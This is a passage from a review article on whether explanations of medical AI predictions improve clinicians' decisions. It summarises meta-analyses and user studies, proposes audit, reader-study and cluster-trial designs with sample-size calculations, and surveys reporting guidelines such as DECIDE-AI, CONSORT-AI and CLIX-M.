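Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. Common problems were missing information about how researchers had assigned people to groups, and the exclusion of participants after assignment. The pooled effect of explained advice compared with plain advice was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. These differences between risk levels were statistically significant (p = 0.02).

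Without the studies at high risk of bias, the overall effect falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. Even so, the best estimate of what explanations add is probably somewhat below 0.09, and the true effect could be zero.

The same pattern doesn't appear in the comparison with no AI, where the effect was larger in studies with a low risk of bias (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37). The finding that AI support as a whole helps people is therefore better supported than the finding that explanations do.

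No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. Feature attributions, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most, had an effect of 0.11, similar examples had 0.07, and counterfactuals had −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The skin-lesion audit also used counterfactuals, but Haag's counterfactual category includes written decision rules, so it is a poor guide to how doctors would respond to altered medical images.

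### How much of this applies to clinicians

Judging by the task descriptions in Haag's appendix, only two of the 27 articles, covering three of the 33 studies, were medical. One article, by Gombolay and colleagues, reported two experiments on diagnosing neurological disorders, the first with members of the public and the second with medical participants. Explanations didn't consistently improve accuracy. In the other, by van der Waa and colleagues, participants chose insulin doses for patients with diabetes. They followed the AI more often when it came with an explanation, but their performance did not differ significantly. This was also the only medical article in the 2022 analysis, where it had the largest gain from explanations of any study, even though that gain was compatible with chance.

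The melanoma, brain tumour and breast ultrasound experiments weren't eligible for Haag's analysis because each clinician worked under several conditions. The analysis also doesn't include the large experiment with a biased model in American hospitals. The pooled estimate therefore comes almost entirely from other people doing other tasks. It is consistent with the small gains in most of the clinical experiments, but it can't replace a meta-analysis of studies with clinicians.

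The pooled estimate also covers only average accuracy. Haag couldn't test whether the effect depends on how accurate the AI is, because most of the studies didn't report the necessary data. Accuracy could therefore improve on average even if mistakes increase in cases where the AI is wrong.

### What healthcare studies measure instead

Healthcare studies often ask clinicians what they think of an explanation without testing whether it improves their decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies of explanations from working AI systems. About 30 measured trust and 33 measured understanding, but only 23 measured how well people did the task. Two addressed reliance, which the review defines as willingness to hand control of a decision to the system. The studies usually relied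 on self-reports to measure understanding, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

The studies were also small, averaging 34.5 participants. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. An experiment that splits 34 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of almost a full standard deviation. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations.

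Hardly any of the 82 studies examined explanations as a tool for developers. Fifty were about decision support, three about improving a model, and one about auditing a model. In the auditing study, health experts inspected a model and could remove risk functions they considered problematic. The review covers only user studies, so it leaves out audits of classifiers that researchers did without one.

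Even on trust, the evidence is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) found ten studies that measured trust in practising clinicians. Trust rose in five, didn't change in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in two. Complex or contradictory explanations could reduce trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, so the count of five is not very informative. One of the five didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and linked only their opinions, finding that those who considered the AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it.

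### Where trust and good decisions part

Higher trust can lead a clinician to accept wrong advice as well as right advice, so it isn't a benefit in itself. Satisfaction isn't either, because a clear and well-designed explanation is pleasant to use even when the prediction it explains is wrong.

In the neurology experiments by Gombolay and colleagues, people who found the AI more explainable tended to make worse decisions, according to Haag's summary. This correlation doesn't prove that feeling informed caused the mistakes, because people who were worse at the task may also have been easier to satisfy. Either way, a hospital that chose its software by asking users how explainable they found it could have chosen badly.

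Rosenbacke describes a study of chemotherapy prescribing in which Naiseh and colleagues measured the behaviour as well as the opinions of 41 physicians and pharmacists. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, and a developer who measured only acceptance would have considered this a success. But the explanations didn't help the participants identify incorrect recommendations.

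Measuring trust can also miss a real benefit. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where all the advice was correct, marks on the image made doctors who weren't radiologists more accurate. Their trust in the advice and confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed, so the review lists the experiment as showing no effect.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found the same gap in a much larger set of 140 studies published up to October 2025. Fifty-seven measured trust, 41 of them through participants' own reports. Only six checked whether trust matched how well the AI performed. Strong and colleagues warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately.

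The review also cites a more encouraging result. In a study that deliberately varied whether the recommendations were correct, clinicians given explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review lists this study among three in which reliance on AI was sometimes linked to overreliance or to a tendency to look for confirmation. The overall score alone doesn't show whether the clinicians got better at rejecting incorrect recommendations.

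### What clinicians say they want

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), reviewed 22 studies, 17 of them qualitative. Health professionals most often wanted to know which features had mattered for a particular patient, and they frequently mentioned heatmaps and similar visual aids as reasons to trust a system. In a Greek survey within the review, clinicians rated the AI's certainty and reasoning as very important, particularly when its diagnosis conflicted with their own. The neurosurgeons who judged brain scans also asked for the heatmap more often when they disagreed with the prediction.

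But that heatmap changed very few of their decisions, and the geneticists who used heatmaps to judge children's faces rated them unhelpful. People may like the idea of a heatmap more than they benefit from it. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed clinicians' preferences among four ways to explain a prediction from the text of health records: two kinds of word highlighting, similar past patients, and reasons written by a language model. Such a survey can help a developer discard a format that clinicians find confusing, but choosing the format that leads to the best decisions requires an experiment in which clinicians receive both right and wrong advice.

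Clinicians also want information about the system as a whole. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) cites interviews in which practitioners asked what data a tool was trained on and how recent the model was. They wanted more guidance on interpreting explanations, and worried that using the tool would add to their workload. Audits and multi-site tests could provide some of this information. For example, a radiologist can read a short note that a classifier performs worse on untreated pneumothorax in a few seconds, and know when to be careful.

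Time is a recurring concern, and explanations that work in a quiet reader study may go unread in a busy clinic. In an earlier study by Naiseh and colleagues, also in Rosenbacke's review, some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that delayed a decision or seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant. Others misread them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Rural doctors in a Chinese study that Liu and colleagues reviewed had so many patients and interruptions that they found it hard to use decision-support software at all.

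### Studies in live care

Researchers have tested AI on patients in live care, but usually as a complete system. Strong and colleagues describe several examples:

- A randomised trial of decision support for asthma measured flare-ups, control of the disease, costs and the time clinicians spent reviewing records.
- A hospital sepsis system sent alerts from the electronic health record. Researchers followed how often staff acted on them and started treatment protocols, as well as deaths adjusted for risk.
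- A trial in obstetric care used a digital stethoscope and AI readings of heart traces to look for weak heart function. It compared the number of cases found with the number found in routine care.

Patient outcomes matter more to patients than a score on stored images, but studies rarely measure them. Only four of the review's 26 studies of treatment decisions defined success by what happened to patients. Most evidence on diagnosis comes from comparisons of short-term measures such as accuracy and reading time.

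A trial of a complete system can't show whether its explanations helped. If the system displays explanations, the difference between the two groups in the trial has two parts:

explained advice − usual care = (plain advice − usual care) + (explained advice − plain advice).

A trial that compares explained advice with usual care measures only the combined effect of the advice and the explanations. Suppose clinicians make the right decision for 70% of patients in usual care, and would do so for 80% with plain advice and 78% with explained advice. The trial would show a gain of 8 points, which the manufacturer might attribute to the explanations, although they reduced the gain by 2 points. If the figure for plain advice were 71%, the trial would show the same gain, but the explanations would account for 7 of the 8 points.

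The total can also include the effects of alerts and training. The sepsis system, for example, interrupted staff with an alert, which could change their behaviour even if nobody looked at the reasons for it. New software may come with training, and Strong and colleagues found that studies with targeted training reported better diagnostic performance and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices. To isolate the explanation's effect, a trial has to give both groups the same predictions, alerts and training, but show the explanation to only one group. None of the three examples above, as the review describes them, made that comparison.

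## Studies that would settle the open questions

A trial in live care would need thousands of patients to show what explanations add to AI advice. Smaller studies, some of which need no new patients, can answer other open questions first. Four designs would cover most of what is still unknown.

| Study | Question | Comparison | Main outcomes | Result that would count against explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
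| Blinded trial of audits | Do explanations help auditors find faults nobody has told them about? | Auditors with explanations and auditors without them | Faults detected, false alarms on sound classifiers | No more detections, or extra detections that come with as many extra false alarms |
| Forecast test | Can an audit predict failures at other hospitals, and does it save time or money? | Forecasts and projects with and without an audit | Accuracy of the forecasts, faults caught, time, cost | Forecasts no better than those made without an audit, or no saving |
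| Reader study | Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions, including when the AI is wrong? | No AI, plain advice, explained advice, advice with an uninformative explanation | Accuracy with right and with wrong advice | The uninformative explanation works as well, or the harm outweighs the gain |
| Trial in care | Do patients do better when their clinicians see explanations? | Clinics with plain advice and clinics with explained advice | Correct decisions confirmed by follow-up, harm to patients | No worthwhile gain, or more missed disease |

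Before starting a study, researchers should choose the smallest gain worth having. They should conclude that explanations fail only if the confidence interval rules out a gain that large. A non-significant result alone wouldn't count against explanations.

The sample sizes below follow the common convention of allowing a 5% chance of reporting an effect when explanations have none, and an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting an effect as large as the researchers expect. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the formulas. Both come from the normal curve, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average and 80% lie below the point 0.84 standard deviations above it.

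### A blinded trial of audits

An independent team would train 20 classifiers with planted faults and 20 without, and give them to auditors in random order. The auditors wouldn't know how many were faulty. For each classifier, they would first say whether it had a serious fault, then name the attribute involved and the direction of its effect. Developers need to know the attribute because they can't repair a classifier if they only suspect that something is wrong with it.

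The faults should vary, because testing twenty classifiers that all rely on the same hospital tag would show little more than how well auditors find that tag. Some faults should be faint or cover the whole image, like a tint, and some should come from a biased selection of real images instead of a mark added by researchers.

A classifier without a planted fault may still have a natural one. If an auditor reports that such a classifier responds to hair, the organisers should test this before scoring it as a false alarm, by changing the hair in a set of images where they can do so cleanly and checking whether the output changes.

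An auditor who guessed would call about half of the faulty classifiers faulty. The number of faulty classifiers needed to distinguish a detection rate *p₁* from a fixed benchmark *p₀* is

*n* = [1.96√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₀*)².

The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance at each rate, and the denominator is the squared difference between the rates. With *p₀* = 0.5 and *p₁* = 0.8, the formula gives 19.3, which rounds up to 20. The auditors would have to detect at least 15 of the 20. Auditors who were guessing would do that about 2% of the time, and auditors with a true detection rate of 80% would do it about 80% of the time.

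Beating a guess is a low standard. To find out what the *explanations* contribute, the organisers need a second group of auditors who have the same images, outputs and test results but no explanations. Both groups' rates are then uncertain, and the formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

If auditors detect 80% of faults with explanations and 50% without, a study comparing the two would need about 36 faulty classifiers per group. Both groups of auditors can examine the same 36.

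Estimating the false-alarm rate also requires a decent sample. If auditors wrongly flag 2 of 20 sound classifiers, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 32%. If they wrongly flag 6 of 60, the interval narrows to about 4% to 21%. At roughly ten hours of dermatologists' time per classifier, even a study of 40 classifiers would take about 400 hours, which is a lot for one research group but manageable for a consortium or a regulator.

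Developers could use the result to judge how much to trust a clean audit. Suppose 30% of new classifiers have a serious fault and audits raise false alarms on 10% of sound ones. If audits detect 80% of faults, a classifier that passes has a 9% chance of being faulty. If they detect only 50%, the chance is 19%. Planted faults are usually easier to find than natural ones, so the true chance would probably be somewhat higher in both cases.

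### Forecasting failures before site tests begin

In a forecast test, auditors examine a finished classifier and, before anyone runs it at the participating hospitals, register the probability that it will fail at each hospital and in each patient group. A second group of experts makes the same forecasts without an audit, from the internal test results and a description of each hospital. The developer must not change the classifier until the hospitals have run it, because a repair would make the forecasts impossible to check.

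A study needs to define "fail" in advance, for example as a sensitivity at least 10 percentage points below the internal result, and to include enough diseased patients. If the true sensitivity is still 90% at the new hospital, a sample of 25 diseased patients would show an apparent failure by chance about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a sample of 100.

The Brier score, the average squared error, suits these forecasts well if a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose the classifier fails in 30% of the combinations of hospital and patient group. A forecaster who knew only this rate and gave every combination a 0.3 probability of failure would score 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. An auditor who gave 0.5 to the combinations that failed and 0.2 to the others would do much better, scoring 0.10. But the auditor also has to beat experts who forecast without seeing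 the audit, since they may already suspect that the classifier will fail at a hospital with older machines.

The study would have to include several classifiers, because twenty forecasts about one classifier aren't independent tests. A single shortcut could make all of them right or wrong together.

Even if an audit's forecasts are good, proving that auditing saves time or money would take a randomized trial of whole projects. Teams would be randomly assigned to audit their classifier before multi-site validation or to go straight to validation, and both groups could repair the faults they find. Researchers would then test every classifier at hospitals that neither group had used, and compare the faults caught earlier, the faults that remain, the time taken and the total cost.

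A trial that counted only the faults found by audits would not show whether false alarms made auditing lose money. In an invented example, an audit costs $40,000 and a second round of site tests costs $200,000. Audits reduce the share of projects that need a second round from 40% to 15%, which saves an average of $50,000 per project, for a net gain of $10,000. If false alarms led half of the teams to spend $30,000 on unnecessary repairs, the average extra cost would be $15,000, and auditing would lose $5,000 per project.

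Distinguishing 40% from 15% takes about 47 projects in each group, by the sample-size formula for two groups. That is 94 in total, and no single company has that many classifiers ready for validation. A cheaper study would give the same classifiers to two teams, only one of which does an audit. Both teams would choose test sites from a pool of hospitals whose images are already in storage. This study would measure faults and time fairly well, but its costs would be partly artificial.

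### A reader study that includes a useless explanation

Experiments with clinicians have already used most parts of a good reader study, but rarely together. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to receive advice with or without step-by-step reasoning, but the diagnoses differed between the groups. A study by He and colleagues kept the insulin recommendations the same and tested scrambled explanations, but only in ten cases and always at the end.

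A better study would have four conditions: no AI, advice alone, advice with an explanation, and the same advice with an uninformative explanation as a placebo. The placebo might be the statement that the software compared this lesion with thousands of others, which sounds like a reason but gives no information about the patient. If the placebo raises accuracy as much as the real explanation does, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

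Scrambled explanations are a good test of whether people read explanations. He and colleagues shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts then checked that none of the results could pass for a rare but plausible case, so a careful clinician could notice the errors. But a visibly absurd explanation might discourage people from following sound advice, which makes scrambled explanations a poor placebo.

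Each clinician could judge 96 cases, 24 in each condition, with the AI wrong in 8 of each 24. The researchers would rotate the cases so that every image appears equally often in every condition but no clinician sees it twice. Random order would prevent practice and tiredness from favouring one condition, which was a problem in the melanoma, insulin and breast ultrasound experiments.

The wrong advice should be a real classifier's mistakes, shown with the explanations its software produced for them. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 studies from their review because people had simulated the AI, reasoning that real models and explanation methods have particular limits that affect the explanations. An invented mistake may also be much easier to spot than a real one.

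When every clinician works under both conditions, the number of clinicians needed is

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / *d*]²,

where *d* is the average change in accuracy divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The 2025 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues implies a *d* of about 0.29. This gives 93 clinicians, or about 95 after a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation. Testing explained advice against both plain advice and the placebo, with a stricter limit of 2.5% on each test, raises the number to about 115.

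Even that estimate may be optimistic. Statistically significant published results tend to exaggerate the true effect, because overestimates are more likely to reach significance. If the real *d* is half as large, the study needs about 375 clinicians.

The figure of 95 also applies only to overall accuracy. Harm from wrong advice takes more people to measure, because each clinician sees only a few wrong predictions. If clinicians get half of these cases right and see *k* of them in each condition, chance alone gives the difference between two conditions a standard deviation of

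√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *k*).

With 8 cases this is 25 percentage points. The study would need roughly 140 clinicians to detect an extra loss of 6 points, which is about what Xu and colleagues measured when they gave lay people written explanations. It would need about 270 if there were only 4 wrong predictions per condition.

Including more wrong advice makes the study cheaper but the AI less realistic. Clinicians who notice that a third of the predictions are wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers can reweight the results to match a real product's accuracy, but this doesn't correct for the added suspicion. Starting with mostly correct practice cases might reduce it.

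A registered trial, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025), covers part of this design. Physicians and medical students look for heart attacks in electrocardiograms, first without AI. In a second round, they are randomly assigned to see the AI's estimated probability either alone or with a heatmap. The trial planned to recruit about 50 people per group between October and December 2025. Its registry entry, last updated on 6 October 2025, contains no results.

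With 50 people in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, which is large compared with the effects in earlier experiments. Adjusting for the first round should increase that chance. The published plan has no placebo explanation and doesn't state how often the AI will be wrong, but it includes several outcomes that other studies have neglected, such as whether participants would order more tests or consult a colleague.

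### Measuring reliance, harm and reading time

One of Bauer's two main outcomes is alignment, the distance between the AI's probability and the participant's. A doctor who copies a wrong prediction exactly has perfect alignment, so it means little unless the researchers report it separately for right and wrong predictions.

Appropriate reliance is easier to interpret as two rates, which require an answer from the clinician before the advice appears:

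- The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that the clinician changes to the right one after right advice.
- The resistance rate is the share of right first answers that the clinician keeps after wrong advice.

Suppose the AI gives advice without explanations. Clinicians correct 120 of their 200 wrong initial answers when the AI is right (60%), and keep 70 of their 100 right ones when the AI is wrong (70%). If explanations raise the first rate to 70% and lower the second to 60%, clinicians are following the AI more often but aren't clearly judging it better. If explanations raise one rate without lowering the other, clinicians have become better at telling good advice from bad.

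Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the AI's advice can change what they do next. To test for this, the researchers could randomly assign half of the clinicians to answer first and show the other half the advice immediately. If explanations have the same effect on final accuracy in both halves, the two rates are probably a fair guide to ordinary practice.

The condition without AI gives a measure of harm that needs no first answer:

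harm = accuracy without AI − accuracy with wrong advice,

with both accuracies taken from the cases the AI gets wrong. If clinicians get 60% of these cases right without AI, 48% with plain advice and 42% with explained advice, wrong advice costs 12 points and the explanation adds another 6. Researchers should calculate this separately for missed disease and false alarms.

*Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer*, an October 2026 review, similarly recommends that clinical evaluations test whether the information on the screen lets clinicians rely on AI appropriately, recognise its errors and override it safely. Studies should measure overriding separately, because a doctor may doubt the advice and still follow it if rejecting it takes six clicks and a written reason.

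*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* recommends comparing decision time, accuracy and confidence when users see explanations and when they see the model's raw output. The software should log the time spent on the whole case and the time the explanation is open, both of which are easy to record. An extra 10 seconds per patient adds 10 minutes to a day with 60 patients. The median time is more informative than the mean, which a few very long readings can distort.

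Testing whether an effect differs by expertise takes far more clinicians than most studies have. If half of the clinicians are specialists, the effect in each half is estimated from half as many people, so its variance is twice that of the overall effect. The variance of the difference between the halves is the sum of the two, or four times that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference between specialists and others as large as the overall effect therefore takes about 375 clinicians, compared with 95 for the overall effect itself.

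A study also needs enough patients in each subgroup it compares. A study with 96 images might include 12 of dark skin, 3 in each condition, which is far too few to show whether explanations help with those images. Researchers should choose one or two subgroup comparisons in advance and collect enough cases for them. If they test twenty subgroups afterwards, one is likely to look significant by chance.

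### A trial in clinics

A trial in clinical care would give every clinic the same classifier, threshold and training, and randomly assign some clinics to also see explanations. Randomizing clinics makes more sense than randomizing patients, because a dermatologist who has seen explanations for fifty patients may have learned something about the classifier and could apply it to the next patient even without an explanation.

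The main outcome could be the share of patients who get a correct decision. For a suspicious mole, the correct decision is to remove it if it is a melanoma and leave it alone if it is harmless. Biopsies settle the diagnosis for moles that clinicians remove, but the rest need follow-up, perhaps for a year, so that a missed melanoma is not counted as a correct decision.

With 80% correct decisions under plain advice and 83% under explained advice, the formula for two groups gives

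*n* = 2.8² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.03²,

or about 2,600 patients in each arm of the trial. This assumes that every patient provides independent information. Patients at one clinic share the same doctors, equipment and neighbourhood, so their results resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinics. With *m* patients per clinic, the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

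1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.02 and each clinic contributes 50 patients, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. Each arm then needs about 5,200 patients from 104 clinics. Recruiting 200 patients per clinic raises the design effect to 4.98, so each arm would need about 13,000 patients and would still need about 65 clinics. Adding clinics is usually better than adding patients at each one.

A trial of this size could be useful even if it found no benefit. If both arms had the same share of correct decisions, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, which would rule out a gain of 3 points but not a gain of 1. Detecting a 1-point gain would take nearly 49,000 patients per arm, and a hospital might reasonably decide that a benefit so small isn't worth the trial.

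Effects on health outcomes are even harder to detect. Suppose explanations lead to three more correct decisions per 100 patients, and one in ten of those decisions spares a patient serious harm. If 5% of patients come to serious harm under plain advice, explanations would lower that to 4.7%. Detecting this difference would take about 80,000 patients per arm, before adjusting for the design effect. The trial should still record deaths, late diagnoses and complications because it could detect a large harm, but it is unlikely to show a benefit in these outcomes.

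The trial would also be too small to measure missed disease precisely. With 5,200 patients per arm, 5% of whom have melanoma, each arm would have 260 melanomas. At a sensitivity of about 90%, the margin of error on the difference between arms is at least 5 points, so explanations could cause several extra missed melanomas per hundred undetected. The reader study has to test for this harm before the trial starts, since its designers can choose how many cases of disease and how much wrong advice to include.

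A small study in live care should also come before the large trial. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) point out in DECIDE-AI, their *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, that users adjust their trust in a system as they see how its recommendations turn out, which affects the system's performance in use. A clinician might read every explanation in the first week and none by the third month. The small study can show when behaviour settles, and so when the large trial should start collecting data.

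### What the reporting guidelines cover

Four reporting guidelines apply to these studies, depending on the stage. DECIDE-AI is for small early studies in live care, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, CONSORT-AI for reports of finished randomised trials, and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy. They cover what researchers should report but don't explain how to design a good study.

DECIDE-AI has 17 reporting items specific to AI and 10 general ones, chosen with the help of 151 experts from 18 countries. It treats clinicians as study participants, so researchers should report the clinicians' experience as well as the patients' characteristics. It emphasises safety and human factors, meaning how people and the system work together. A comparison group without AI is optional, because studies at this stage are usually too small to prove a benefit.

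The DECIDE-AI group discussed items on interpretability and users' trust but left both out. Some experts argued that an output can be clinically valuable whether or not anyone can interpret it, and the group knew of no accepted way to measure interpretability or trust. Vasey and colleagues say the omissions reflect a need for more research rather than a lack of interest.

SPIRIT-AI (*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) adds 15 items to the standard checklist for trial protocols. Its companion, CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*), adds 14 to the one for trial reports. Both require researchers to state the algorithm's version, how they handle poor-quality images, what the system outputs and how that contributes to decisions.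 Researchers also have to describe any analysis of the AI's errors or justify not doing one. The underlying protocol checklist requires the assumptions behind the sample size, which for a trial in clinics should include the intraclass correlation.

Neither checklist has an item on explanations, but both cover them indirectly because the CONSORT-AI glossary lists heatmaps as a form of output. A trial that shows clinicians a heatmap must therefore report this. However, it can comply fully without including a group that sees only the prediction.

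Trial reports comply fairly well with the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements, although only 10 mentioned using the guideline. The reports often omitted the algorithm's version, which matters here because an update can change both the predictions and the explanations.

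*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is the newest of the four, published in September 2025. It adds AI-specific items to a checklist for studies that compare a test's results with the true diagnosis. The site tests in a forecast study make this comparison. A study that measures only accuracy can't show whether an explanation changes a clinician's decision, even if it is fully reported.

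A fifth checklist deals with explanations directly. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) propose 14 items and call the checklist provisional. Developers would state what the explanations are for, compare them with a known right answer where one exists, and measure how much they vary when the model or method changes slightly. Under one item, which is close to an audit, developers would compare the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions and report whether this led to improvements.

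Many studies could benefit from such a checklist. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that 193 validated their explanations in some way. Most of the 193 used feedback from experts or users, and only 10 relied on quantitative measures alone.

No item in CLIX-M requires a comparison with advice given without an explanation. Clinicians use it to rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability, where coherence means fitting what clinicians already believe. GPT-4V's argument that a harmless mole was a melanoma because its two halves didn't match might have scored well on all three.
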